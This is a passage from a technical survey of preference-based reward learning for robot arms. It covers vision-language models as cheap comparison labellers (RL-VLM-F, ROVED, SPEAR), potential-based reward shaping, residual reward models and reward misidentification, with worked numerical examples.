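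Without training on preferences, the best of six robot models completed 97.5% of the tasks with a preference about movement and all of the tasks with a preference about the choice of skill. Its satisfaction scores were only 24% and 25% respectively, so a completed run earned about a quarter of the available credit on average. Measured by task success alone, this model would have looked nearly perfect.

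After the model was trained on demonstrations of the preferences, preference satisfaction averaged 82% across all preference types. It fell to 28% when the same tasks and preferences came up in a layout the model had not seen. Task success also fell, from 85% to 37%, which means much of the loss came from robots that could no longer do the task. With the same total number of demonstrations, spreading them over five layouts worked better than recording more in each of two layouts.

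These models learned from demonstrations, so the drop does not show that a reward learned from rankings would fail in the same way. RAPL's reward transferred well between robot arms, but the table and objects stayed the same. In a different kitchen, the new images would also have to match a preferred video from the old one, and an encoder that still responds to the background would give a good grip a low reward. Li and colleagues' result on layouts suggests that taking the 20 rankings from videos recorded in several places would be an easy precaution.

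## Letting a vision-language model answer the easy comparisons

RAPL and VOTP got more training data from a few human answers by copying them to new pairs of behaviours. A pretrained vision-language model can also answer comparisons itself. Because it was trained on millions of captioned pictures, it can usually tell an open drawer from a closed one, and many comparisons in robot training need little more. The owner could then answer only the comparisons that the model gets wrong, if the algorithm can find them.

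### A machine as the only teacher

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces the human labeller entirely. A person only writes one sentence describing the goal, such as minimising the distance between a cube and a hole. The algorithm picks two random camera images from the robot's experience and sends them, with the sentence, to a large vision-language model. The model first describes how well each image achieves the goal. The algorithm then feeds this description back in a second prompt, and the model chooses the first image, the second image or no visible difference. The algorithm discards pairs labelled as having no visible difference, fits a reward model to the rest and trains the policy with PEBBLE.

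On six of seven simulated tasks, all but folding a cloth, the resulting policies matched or beat policies trained on labels from the benchmark's own reward. Sweeping a cube into a hole went better with the vision-language model's labels. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the benchmark's hand-written reward also gives credit for grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require. On every task, asking the same model for a score between 0 and 1 worked worse than asking it for comparisons. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) nevertheless argues for absolute ratings, which it found more efficient than comparisons.

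The vision-language model's labels were right more often than wrong, and they were more accurate when the two images differed more in progress. For the robot-arm tasks, the researchers made the arm transparent in the images so that the model would focus on the object. This works if the object's final position is all that matters, but it removes all evidence of how the arm moved.

### Cheaper labels from an embedding model

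Large vision-language models are slow. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) measured about five seconds per comparison in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*. Their method, ROVED, gets most of its labels from a *vision-language embedding model*, a smaller model that scores how well an image matches a text and produces a label in under 0.009 seconds. ROVED sends only some of the doubtful comparisons to a slower, more reliable teacher.

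The embedding model has a text encoder $F_L$ and an image encoder $F_I$, which output lists of numbers of the same length. The score of a camera image $o_t$ for a task description $l$ is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

$$s_t = \frac{F_L(l)\cdot F_I(o_t)}{\lVert F_L(l)\rVert\,\lVert F_I(o_t)\rVert}$$

ROVED adds up the scores over each 50-step segment and labels the segment with the larger sum as preferred. Suppose the text is "open the drawer". In segment A the drawer slides out, and in segment B the gripper hovers beside the handle. If the images score 0.24 on average in A and 0.22 in B, the sums are 12 and 11, so ROVED labels A as preferred.

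These labels are too noisy to use alone. Ghosh and colleagues tried two embedding models, LIV and DecisionNCE, as the only source of reward, and neither produced a policy with meaningful success.

### Keep, flip or ask

To find the bad labels, ROVED compares each one with the current prediction of the reward model. Neural networks tend to fit correct labels before they memorise wrong ones, so a label that the reward model contradicts is suspect. ROVED measures the disagreement by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between label and prediction. For a label that names a winner, this is

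$$D = -\ln P_\theta(\text{label})$$

where $P_\theta(\text{label})$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the labelled answer.

The lower threshold comes from an argument about wrong labels. Suppose the reward model's loss on correct labels never exceeds $\rho$. It then gives every correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, which leaves at most $1-e^{-\rho}$ for a wrong label. The disagreement on a wrong label is therefore at least $-\ln(1-e^{-\rho})$, or roughly $-\ln\rho + \rho/2$. ROVED estimates $\rho$ from the labels it kept in the latest update and adds a margin:

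$$\tau_{\text{lower}} = -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2} + \beta_t\, s_D$$

Here $s_D$ is the standard deviation of the disagreement across comparisons so far. The factor $\beta_t$ falls from 3 to 1, so ROVED allows more disagreement early in training, while the reward model is still changing a lot. The upper threshold is fixed at $3\ln 10$, or 6.9, which corresponds to a probability of 0.1%.

With $\rho = 0.5$, $s_D = 0.3$ and $\beta_t = 1$, the lower threshold is 1.24, which corresponds to a probability of 29%. The drawer comparison, which the embedding model labelled A, can then have three outcomes:

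| Reward model's probability for A | Disagreement | What ROVED does |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.22 | Keeps the label A |
| 5% | 3.0 | Treats the pair as uncertain and may send it to the teacher |
| 0.05% | 7.6 | Flips the label to B |

In the first and last cases, the reward model trains on the pair without the teacher seeing it. In the middle case, if the pair is sent to the teacher, the teacher's answer replaces the machine's label. Every 3,000 steps, ROVED draws 128 new pairs and sends the teacher at most 32.

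ROVED's thresholds apply to disagreement, although Ghosh and colleagues call the middle group uncertain. If the reward model gives A and B equal odds, the disagreement is only 0.69, so in this example ROVED keeps the label. PEBBLE's entropy rule would have ranked the same pair first for human labeling. Since ROVED also doesn't consider how close the two sums were, it can train on the label of a pair that neither model can judge.

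### Tuning the embedding model

The teacher's answers also improve the embedding model. ROVED leaves the two encoders unchanged and adds a small trainable network on top of each. It trains these networks with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, using the summed image-text scores as returns. If the teacher prefers B in the drawer comparison, training raises B's summed score for "open the drawer" relative to A's.

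The added image network also learns to predict the robot's action from two consecutive images, which requires no teacher. Training reduces $\lVert \hat a_t - a_t\rVert^2$, where $\hat a_t$ is the predicted action and $a_t$ is the real one. The prediction would fail if the embedding discarded small movements of the gripper, so the network learns to retain them.

When Ghosh and colleagues removed the action prediction, success rose and then fell. They explain that the teacher's answers concern an early, clumsy policy, so an embedding model tuned only on those answers performs poorly on better behaviour. Success also rose and then fell when they removed the tuning. Sending the teacher random pairs instead of doubtful ones worked worse than the full method, although it could still beat PEBBLE with the same number of answers.

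### Savings on Meta-World

Ghosh and colleagues tested ROVED on eight tasks from Meta-World, a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The arm had to open and close a door, a drawer and a window, press a button, and sweep an object into a hole. To set the budgets, they ran PEBBLE with 1,000 to 30,000 answers per task and looked for the smallest number that gave more than 50% success. They averaged each result over five runs.

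On most tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE with half as many teacher answers. The saving was larger for pressing the button (63.5%), sweeping (66.6%) and opening the drawer (80%). SURF and MRN, two methods designed to need less feedback, did somewhat better than PEBBLE at small budgets but worse than ROVED on every task. ROVED's reward model still trained on 30,000 labels per task, and the embedding model supplied those that didn't come from the teacher.

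The savings were larger when a new task started from an embedding model tuned on a related one. Ghosh and colleagues reused a model tuned on opening a door for opening a drawer, and one tuned on closing a window for opening it. ROVED then needed 75% to 90% fewer answers than PEBBLE, and in the best case 2,500 instead of 25,000. The paper calls these savings cumulative, but the figures appear to cover only the second task. If PEBBLE needs 25,000 answers for each of two tasks, and ROVED needs 50% fewer on the first and 90% fewer on the second, the total falls from 50,000 to 15,000, or by 70%. A person working at the speed of Christiano and colleagues' contractors would still need two to three and a half hours to give 2,500 answers.

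The teacher in these tests was almost certainly a program, so the savings haven't been shown with human teachers. The paper says a teacher may be a person or a vision-language model, but it describes no human raters. Running PEBBLE five times on each of eight tasks, with 30,000 answers per run, would take 1.2 million answers, or 1,000 hours at three seconds per answer. In a smaller test with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the teacher, ROVED did at least as well with 10,000 of Gemini's answers as RL-VLM-F did with 20,000.

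### Predicting whether the model can answer

A vision-language model often gives no answer because two images look too similar. SPEAR, by Wu and colleagues, is designed to predict this before querying the model. It uses no human answers, but each comparison takes about 30 seconds with the large open model InternVL3-78B, so unanswered ones waste a lot of computing time.

A small network trained on the vision-language model's earlier replies estimates the probability that the model will answer a new pair. The network compares the two images as a whole and region by region, because an overall comparison can miss details such as a slightly open gripper. SPEAR multiplies the estimated probability by the pair's information gain. A pair with a gain of 0.5 bits and a 20% chance of an answer scores 0.10, while one with 0.3 bits and a 90% chance scores 0.27. SPEAR then selects a varied batch from the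 high-scoring pairs.

SPEAR reached 30% success at opening a drawer after 960 comparisons, 29.6% of which the vision-language model left unanswered. RL-VLM-F, which selects pairs at random, needed 1,640 comparisons, with 55.5% left unanswered. SPEAR used 676 answers and RL-VLM-F used 729, so nearly all of the saving came from avoiding unanswered comparisons rather than from getting more informative answers. A test with a simulated vision-language model supports this. Selecting pairs at random led to 14% success on the drawer task, selecting by information gain alone to 21%, by the predicted chance of an answer alone to 70%, and by both to 81%.

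Across six Meta-World tasks, SPEAR reached 88.9% success and RL-VLM-F reached 65.1%. Part of this lead comes from exploration. SPEAR starts with a rough reward that a vision-language model writes as code, based on quantities such as the distance from gripper to handle. It switches to the learned reward when progress stalls and mixes in periods of random movement. In a separate test, removing both exploration aids lowered final success from 88% to 25%.

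Wu and colleagues also trained a real arm to open a drawer, open a window and push a ball, using 500 to 720 machine-answered comparisons per task. Someone still had to reset the object every 50 steps, about 360 times for the drawer. The paper reports when training levelled off, but not how often the trained arm succeeded.

### How accurate are machine teachers?

Wu and colleagues tested five vision-language models on pairs of frames from a single demonstration, asking which frame showed more progress.

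| Frames apart | Declined | Correct when answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75.9% | 61.5% |
| 6–10 | 70.5% | 84.9% |
| 11–20 | 67.4% | 97.1% |
| 21–30 | 48.3% | 99.2% |
| More than 30 | 28.3% | 99.7% |

This is an easy test, because both frames come from one successful attempt and the later one is always the right answer. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder test that compares failed, clumsy and successful attempts at the same task. With RL-VLM-F's prompt, GPT-5 mini ordered only 55.5% of the pairs correctly. It did little better, at 65.1%, when one of the two attempts was at a different task. The prompt shows only the last frame of each attempt and lets the model decline to choose. If declined pairs counted as misses, fewer than 44.5% of the labels would have been wrong.

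Robometer itself got 82.5% and 97.6% of these pairs right. It is a *general-purpose robot reward model*, meaning it is trained once on recordings from many robots and then scores new tasks from a video and an instruction. Its training data contain over a million trajectories from 21 types of robot. Liang and colleagues built the training comparisons without asking people for preferences. They ranked a success above a failure, a video of the requested task above a video of another task, and a normal video above one that runs partly backwards. If errors are equally likely in either direction, an answer with 82.5% accuracy carries 0.33 bits of information, compared with less than 0.01 bits at 55.5%.

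In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) had 22 models score robot videos from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). On 2,831 videos with human-checked scores, their own model, RoboReward 8B, was off by 0.67 points on average, GPT-5 mini by 0.69 and Gemini 3 Pro by 0.85. Accuracy also varied widely between robots and scenes. They then trained a real robot arm with different sources of reward and ran 20 trials per task.

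| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Robometer did better than the smaller RoboReward 4B in Liang and colleagues' own test. An arm's success rate at moving a bowl from a dish rack to a table rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer's reward and to 55% with RoboReward's. RoboReward often gave top scores when the arm picked up the wrong object.

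The general vision-language models in these tests date from 2025, so newer ones may be more accurate. But the tests mostly measure whether the robot did the task, and RoboReward's five-point scale depends only on the final state of the scene. *R2S-Eval* (2026) has a vision-language model compare the overall quality of two attempts, as a substitute for human judgement. Even a model that matched most people's judgement could be wrong about what a particular owner prefers.

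### When nobody asks the owner

Suppose an owner wants the drawer opened gently, and an image scores 0.30 for "open the drawer" if the drawer is open and 0.20 if it is closed. If an arm yanks the drawer open after 10 of 50 steps, its image scores add up to 14. If it eases the drawer open after 40 steps, they add up to 11, so the embedding model's label favours the yank. If the reward model has learned from similar labels and gives the yank an 80% chance of being preferred, the disagreement is only 0.22, so ROVED keeps the label and never shows the owner the pair. Changing the text to "open the drawer gently" may not help, because a single image doesn't show speed and the sum ignores the order of the images.

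ROVED begins with 250 answers from the teacher, but it collects them after only 6,000 steps of random movement and exploration, when the arm may hardly have opened the drawer. Few of the answers may therefore compare gentle with rough opening. If enough of them did, the reward model's predictions would contradict the embedding model's, and ROVED would send those pairs to the owner.

When two images show a drawer equally open, SPEAR is more likely to skip the pair than to mislabel it. The images look alike, so the vision-language model doesn't pick one, and SPEAR learns to avoid similar pairs. These comparisons would be good ones to pass to the owner, but SPEAR has no human teacher. On the real arm, Wu and colleagues found that exploration could involve pushing too hard on a handle. They addressed this by limiting the workspace and adding a hand-written penalty, not through the comparisons.

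A second machine judge may not catch the error either. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) describes a robot that was supposed to put an onion in a pot but moved an egg instead. The correct score was 1 out of 5, but two RoboReward models gave 4 and 5, and two Qwen3-VL models both gave 5. RoboReward is a tuned version of Qwen3-VL, so a shared mistake is not surprising. The example was chosen to show the strength of the paper's own model, so we can't infer from it how common such mistakes are.

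The owner still doesn't need to judge whether the drawer opened, because RoboReward's results on that task came close to those with a person. The weakness is in how ROVED selects questions for the owner. A simple safeguard would be to have the owner check a random sample of the labels that ROVED kept. If 10% of those labels contradict the owner's wishes, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one such label and would take about two minutes to check. If only 1% do, the chance falls to 26%. Sampling from pairs in which both attempts succeed would therefore be better, because the right answer for those pairs depends on how the owner prefers the drawer to be opened.

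## Using learned preferences as reward shaping

The wrong labels that ROVED keeps are harmful because they help define what the robot learns to do. They would matter less if the learned preferences only helped the robot reach a goal that someone had already defined. A reward of 1 for an open drawer and 0 otherwise is easy to write, but an arm that moves at random may never open the drawer, and then every attempt gets a reward of 0. *Reward shaping* adds a term to the task's reward so that the policy learns faster.

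A poorly designed reward bonus changes what the robot learns. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a 1998 study in which an agent riding a bicycle received a bonus for progress towards its goal. The agent rode in circles, collecting the bonus repeatedly, instead of reaching the goal. A bonus for moving closer has this effect whenever moving away carries no penalty, because every loop then earns a bonus.

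### A bonus that cancels out

*Potential-based shaping* prevents this. It starts from a *potential function* Φ, which scores how promising each state is, and uses the change in that score as the bonus for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so a reward $t$ steps ahead counts only $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one.

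Suppose γ is 0.9. The gripper starts away from the drawer (potential 0.2), grasps the handle (0.7), and slips off (0.1). The attempt then ends (0).

| Step | Shaping term | After discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Takes hold of the handle | 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Slips off | 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.61 | −0.549 |
| Attempt ends | 0.9 × 0 − 0.1 = −0.10 | −0.081 |

The discounted terms add up to −0.2, which is minus the potential of the starting state. The same happens on every path. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the sum is

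$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t}\Phi(s_t)-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every state between the first and the last appears once in each sum with the same factor, so it cancels. If the final state has potential zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The robot's actions can't change the potential of its starting state, so shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount and preserves their ranking. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999. They also proved that no other kind of bonus for moving between states preserves the optimal policy in every environment.

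Paying Φ itself at every step would instead favor holding the handle over opening the drawer. An arm that holds the handle forever without pulling would collect 0.7 + 0.63 + 0.567 + ..., or 7 in total. An arm that takes hold and opens the drawer on the next step would collect 0.7 plus a discounted task reward of 0.9, or 1.6. With potential-based shaping, holding on earns 0.43 for the first step and −0.07 for each step after that, which again adds up to −0.2 after discounting. Opening the drawer earns −0.2 + 0.9 = 0.7, so it is the better choice.

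The shaping formula must include γ. If the bonus is just the plain difference in potential, an arm that holds on forever gets a bonus of 0.5 and one that slips off gets −0.12. The potential must also be zero when an episode ends because time has run out. Otherwise the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains, and the robot is rewarded for ending in a promising state.

The bonus cannot change which policy is best, so the only benefit it can offer is helping the robot find that policy sooner. When the learner keeps a separate value estimate for each action in each state, shaping has the same effect as starting those estimates at Φ instead of zero.

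### Learning the potential from image comparisons

Writing a potential function usually takes expert knowledge. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, learn one from comparisons instead. Like RL-VLM-F, their method, VLM-PBRS, gets its labels from a vision-language model given a one-sentence goal such as "Open a drawer."

The robot first explores for 10,000 steps. Every 4,000 steps after that, the algorithm draws 20 random pairs of images from the robot's experience and asks the model which image is closer to the goal. A single prompt asks it to describe what the images have in common, then how they differ with respect to the goal, and then to choose the first, the second or neither. A neural network learns a score $r_\psi$ for each image from these labels, using the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The potential is

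$$\Phi(s) = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s \text{ ends the episode}\\ 0.9\,\sigma\big(r_\psi(s)\big) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The function σ maps any score to a value between 0 and 1. An image with a score of −2 gets a potential of 0.11, and one with a score of 2 gets 0.79. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments, moving from the first image to the second earns a bonus of 0.68.

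After each network update, the algorithm recomputes the shaping terms for all stored experience, much as PEBBLE relabels its stored steps. Soft actor-critic then trains the policy on the task reward plus the bonus. A full run of a million steps uses about 5,000 labels, all from small models that fit on one graphics card. The model has 16 billion parameters for the Meta-World tasks and 8 billion for Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen full of distracting objects.

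The other source of supervision is the task reward, which is 1 for every step in which the object is in its goal position. A simulator can compute this directly, but on a real robot someone has to supply a sensor or classifier that detects success.

### Useful guidance from poor labels

Müller and Kudenko compared VLM-PBRS with the task reward alone, a detailed hand-written reward, and RL-VLM-F's learned reward added directly to the task reward. They ran each version five times and scored it by its return on the original task reward, so no method could do well by collecting bonuses. To evaluate the labels, they took 100 images per task from expert runs and had the vision-language model compare every pair in both orders.

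| Task | Label accuracy | VLM-PBRS against the task reward alone | Learned reward added directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press button | 59.4% | Much faster | Interfered with learning |
| Open window | 54.7% | Faster | Similar to VLM-PBRS |
| Open drawer | 47.7% | Slightly better | Worse than VLM-PBRS |
| Open door | 48.5% | Slightly better | Worse than VLM-PBRS |
| Open microwave | 75.3% | Faster | Similar to VLM-PBRS |
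| Turn on burner | 70.2% | Faster | Interfered with learning |
| Flip light switch | 60.4% | Faster | Interfered with learning |

The first four tasks are from Meta-World and the last three from Franka Kitchen. Always choosing the same position would be right 49.5% of the time, so the labels for the drawer and the door were no better than guessing. Even on those two tasks, VLM-PBRS did no worse than the task reward alone. On the button task, policies also learned faster with VLM-PBRS than with the hand-written reward. Learning on the Franka Kitchen tasks was slower and less reliable despite the more accurate labels, because the arm has more joints to control and the goal is harder to find.

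These accuracies may not hold during training. The test images came from experts who finished within 50 steps, but the training pairs come from the robot's own clumsy attempts, where the differences between images are less clear.

The Meta-World labels were also strongly biased towards the second image, which the vision-language model chose in at least 80% of comparisons on every task. The counts for the button task imply that the model was right about three times in four when it chose the first image, but only 55% of the time when it chose the second. Random ordering stops this bias from favouring any particular state, but the bias still wastes most of the labels. Asking about each pair in both orders and keeping only consistent answers would filter out much of the noise, but would take twice as much computation.

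### How accuracy affects learning speed

To isolate the effect of label accuracy on the door task, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with a program and flipped a fixed share of its labels. They ran each setting 20 times. The robot learned faster with more accurate labels, and the benefit was clear at 60% accuracy and above. Below 50%, the bonus steered the robot away from the door, and early in training it did worse than with the task reward alone.

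Even with every label wrong, the robot eventually learned the task and did better than it had without shaping. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the bonus made exploration more efficient even when it was misleading. This may be because a positive potential gives a small penalty for standing still in any state, which pushes the robot to try other actions. The task reward alone is also a weak baseline, since in many of those runs the robot never reached the goal and so had nothing to learn from.

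Five labels per batch gave the worst results on all four Meta-World tasks, but 10, 20 and 40 performed about equally well. On the button and window tasks, VLM-PBRS came close to the best policy within 200,000 steps. At ten labels per batch, that takes about 475 labels, which a person could give in 24 to 40 minutes at the speed of Christiano and colleagues' contractors. People would probably also be right more than 59% of the time. Müller and Kudenko did not test human teachers, but this estimate suggests that one person could give enough feedback for shaping to work.

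*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from real robots for a related method, which uses a model's estimate of task progress as the potential. After the model was adapted to a new task with one demonstration, the policy's success rate rose from near zero to 95% in about 150 attempts, or one hour of robot time. This took little new supervision, but the progress model had already learned from 3,400 hours of video in which people marked the key moments.

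Tan and colleagues also offer a check for situations unlike the training data. The model estimates progress once relative to the start and once relative to the goal. When the two estimates disagree, the algorithm relies mostly on the previous estimate. If the shaping is done correctly, a wrong estimate cannot change the best policy, but it can waste an hour of robot time.

### Where the guarantee stops helping

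The proof concerns the best policy, not how long the robot takes to find it. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that changes that make no difference in theory can determine whether a robot learns at all.

The scale of the potential affects how quickly the robot learns. If the state just before the goal had a potential of 1.5, the step into the goal would earn 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The robot's first success would be penalized, and it would need many more successes to learn that reaching the goal is good. VLM-PBRS therefore caps the potential at 0.9, below the goal reward of 1.

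The cap doesn't prevent a second problem. If the potential rises by δ in one step, the bonus is negative whenever

$$\delta < \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\Phi(s)$$

Suppose the drawer's potential rises evenly from 0 to 0.9 over 200 steps, or 0.0045 per step, and γ is 0.99. Once the potential passes 0.45, the robot receives a negative bonus even when it makes steady progress. It still gets more reward by continuing than by stopping, but a learner whose estimates start at zero may at first avoid the right action.

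Adding the same constant to the potential of every non-terminal state can correct such mismatches. This shifts every bonus except the last step's by the same amount. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car loses one point per step until it reaches the top of a hill, a shift that cancelled this penalty produced the best policies. With most other shifts, the agent did not solve the task reliably. The correction can also lead to bad policies because the last step's bonus changes by the whole constant. In a grid world with the same penalty, the agent in some runs learned to wait in a square where an earlier episode had timed out, because ending there had earned a large bonus.

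VLM-PBRS also changes its potential during training. The guarantee can still hold if the bonus for each step uses the first state's potential when the robot left it and the next state's potential when the robot arrived. Bahrpeyma warns that this is easy to get wrong with stored experience. If the algorithm revises the potential of holding the handle from 0.7 to 0.4 but updates only the arrival term, the arrival and departure terms no longer cancel and leave −0.27 in the sum. Recomputing both, as VLM-PBRS does, restores the cancellation. The reward then changes slightly after every update, and there is no theorem on how quickly the learner will adapt.

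The potential in VLM-PBRS depends on one camera image instead of the full state. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which also uses an image-based reward model as a potential, cautions that the guarantee does not apply in this case. That seems stricter than the proof requires, because the shaping terms still cancel if the algorithm gives each image one score and uses that score both when the robot arrives at a state and when it leaves. A detail the camera can't see, such as a loose grip behind the drawer front, mainly makes the guidance worse.

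Other recent work reports practical failures. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) describes manipulation tasks in which near misses, such as dropping an object at the last step, are so close to success that they can destabilise training. It adds a second potential that rises with each milestone the robot reaches. *MAPL* (2026) found that potential differences improved its own learned reward for walking robots, but adding them to two other learned rewards often made training unstable or stopped progress early. The paper attributes this to the quality of those rewards, which is plausible because shaping preserves the underlying reward's optimum even when that optimum is bad.

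### What shaping cannot teach

Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, whether the preference labels behind it are right or wrong. Suppose the owner wants the drawer opened gently, and the task reward pays 1 when it opens. With γ at 0.99, an arm that yanks the drawer open after 10 steps has a return of 0.90, and one that eases it open after 40 steps has a return of 0.67. Shaping subtracts the same starting potential from both, so yanking would still have the higher return even if the owner answered a thousand comparisons in favour of the gentle movement.

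The chip bag differs slightly because its task reward gives the edge grip and the squeeze the same score. If both lift the bag equally fast, both are optimal, and they remain so under any potential. The owner's answers might lead the robot to find the edge grip first, but nothing in the reward would keep it from drifting back to the squeeze.

A potential can therefore help the robot make progress towards a goal that the task reward already describes completely, but it can't teach the robot to value anything that reward leaves out.

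### Correcting a rough reward

*Residual Reward Models* also starts from an existing reward, but uses the comparisons to change it. The reward for a step is

$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'\big(s,a,r^0(s,a)\big)$$

Here $r^0$ is a rough reward available before training, called the *prior*, and $r'$ is a correction that a neural network learns from the teacher's answers. The algorithm fits the sum of the two to those answers with the Bradley-Terry model, keeping the prior fixed. Suppose the prior gives the yank a return of 3 and the gentle opening a return of 2. The prior alone predicts a 27% chance that the teacher prefers the gentle opening. If the teacher prefers it more often than that, the correction can add 2 to its return, which raises the prediction to 73%. The gentle opening then has the higher return, so training the policy on the summed reward favors it.

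The correction for any step lies between −1 and 1, so it can offset a difference of at most 2 between the priors of two steps. The method rescales large priors so that the correction can still offset them.

The priors came from three sources:

- a short hand-written formula, such as minus the distance from the gripper to the object
- a reward function that GPT-5 wrote as code from the task description and the simulator's source
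- a reward inferred from 50 demonstrations

All three led to better results than PEBBLE on the manipulation tasks. But a sensible prior can mislead, as did the code that GPT-5 wrote for a two-legged walker. It added up points for speed, posture and height, so a robot that stood still at the right height got half the maximum score. Training on the comparisons had to undo this before the robot could learn to walk, and learning was slower than with a simple penalty for leaning over.

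Using a fixed prior also worked better than training a reward model on demonstrations and then adjusting the same network with comparisons. On a button-pressing task, the adjusted network stalled at 20% success, while the same reward with a separate correction reached 100%. The adjusted network almost stopped changing as soon as the training objective switched.

### Defective priors and few answers

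In tests on pressing a button and unlocking a door, policies trained only on the priors succeeded at most 60% of the time. With the learned correction, they reached 100%, even when the prior rewarded only moving the gripper to the object. The method also reached 100% on the button task when the hand-written prior was reversed to reward moving away. The correction network receives the prior's value as an input, so it can learn that a low value marks good behaviour. On the door task, however, the reversed prior made learning slower than with PEBBLE, which had no prior.

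Experiments on these tasks usually use 5,000 answers from a simulated teacher. When the researchers cut each round from 50 questions to 5, for a total of 500 answers, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%. With the hand-written and GPT-5 priors, the success rate stayed at 85% or more. The prior from demonstrations worked less well with small rounds because it offered little guidance in situations the demonstrations had not covered.

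The tests with wrong answers show the harm in letting comparisons change the goal. In the table, the standard method is PEBBLE for the inconsistent teacher, whose answers follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and MRN for the other two teachers.

| Success at pressing a button | Inconsistent teacher | 10% wrong answers | 15% wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method, no prior | 71.8% | 16.0% | 2.3% |
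| Hand-written prior | 98.5% | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5 prior | 94.9% | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Prior from demonstrations | 86.6% | 46.5% | 28.8% |

A good prior protects a residual reward when 10% of answers are wrong, but success falls to less than half at 15%. VLM-PBRS learned a similar button task quickly with 40% of its labels wrong. The two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, especially since VLM-PBRS also received a true signal of success, but the contrast fits the theory. Wrong labels slow VLM-PBRS down, whereas in a residual reward they can change which behaviour is best.

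The method also worked on a physical Franka arm, although the policies were trained in simulation with a program answering the preference queries. After 800,000 training steps, the arm picked up a cube and carried it to a target in 95% of attempts, while PEBBLE never succeeded. When the task was to push the cube, the method succeeded in 95% of attempts and PEBBLE in 90%.

### Choosing between the two

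The human test of residual rewards, which used 400 answers about opening a window, hints that people want things a task reward omits. In one pair of clips, the window-opening reward favoured one movement, but most volunteers preferred the other because the higher-scoring one looked clumsy or indirect. Such answers could change the best policy when used to learn a residual reward, but not when used to learn a potential. However, the study measured only whether the window opened, not whether the movement became less clumsy.

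A designer can choose between the methods by checking whether the owner prefers some runs over others that earn the same task reward. If the owner finds them equally acceptable, the task reward is complete, and potential-based shaping can use cheap, unreliable labels at little risk. If the owner does have a preference, as with the chip bag, the comparisons have to change the reward itself.

A robot could use both. The owner could compare a few successful runs to teach a correction for gentleness, while a vision-language model supplies thousands of labels for a potential that guides the arm to the handle. Mistakes by the vision-language model would affect only the speed of learning, and the owner's limited time would go to the part of the reward that only the owner can judge. None of these studies has tried this combination. It would also offer no guarantee against mistakes in the owner's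 answers, and people may well get more than one in ten wrong when two successful runs look much alike.

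## When the learned reward fits the answers and still misleads the robot

Even when the teacher's answers are correct, a reward model can predict them almost perfectly and still train a robot to do something the teacher never wanted. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) call this *reward misidentification* in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. The reward model relies on the wrong features, and nobody notices because those features were correlated with the right ones in the comparisons. The danger is greatest when the learned reward is the robot's whole objective, since using the same reward as a shaping potential would leave the best policy unchanged.

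### Two rewards that give the same answers

In one of Tien and colleagues' simulated tasks, a robot arm feeds a person with a spoon. Let $x$ be the signed distance in centimetres from the mouth to the spoon, positive in front of the face and negative behind the head. The teacher wants the spoon at the mouth, so the true reward is $-|x|$. A reward model might instead learn $-x$.

| Spoon's position | True reward, $-\lvert x\rvert$ | Learned reward, $-x$ |
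|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front | −20 | −20 |
| 10 cm in front | −10 | −10 |
| 2 cm in front | −2 | −2 |
| 15 cm behind | −15 | +15 |

The two rewards are equal at every position in front of the face, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts the same probabilities from both, and both have the same loss. More comparisons of such positions would not distinguish them, whether used for training or held out for testing.

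A single comparison between a spoon at the mouth and a spoon behind the head would distinguish the two rewards. If they were equally likely beforehand, the answer would provide almost one bit of information. Without that comparison, a policy trained on $-x$ moves the spoon as far behind the head as the arm can reach.

Tien and colleagues' reward model made this mistake. Nearly all the recorded runs approached the mouth from the front, and the model learned to reward a smaller signed distance. The trained robot brought the spoon towards the back of the person's head. The feeding robot's reward model had all the inputs it needed, unlike the one for the passenger who disliked braking, which had no braking feature.

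### High accuracy, poor policies

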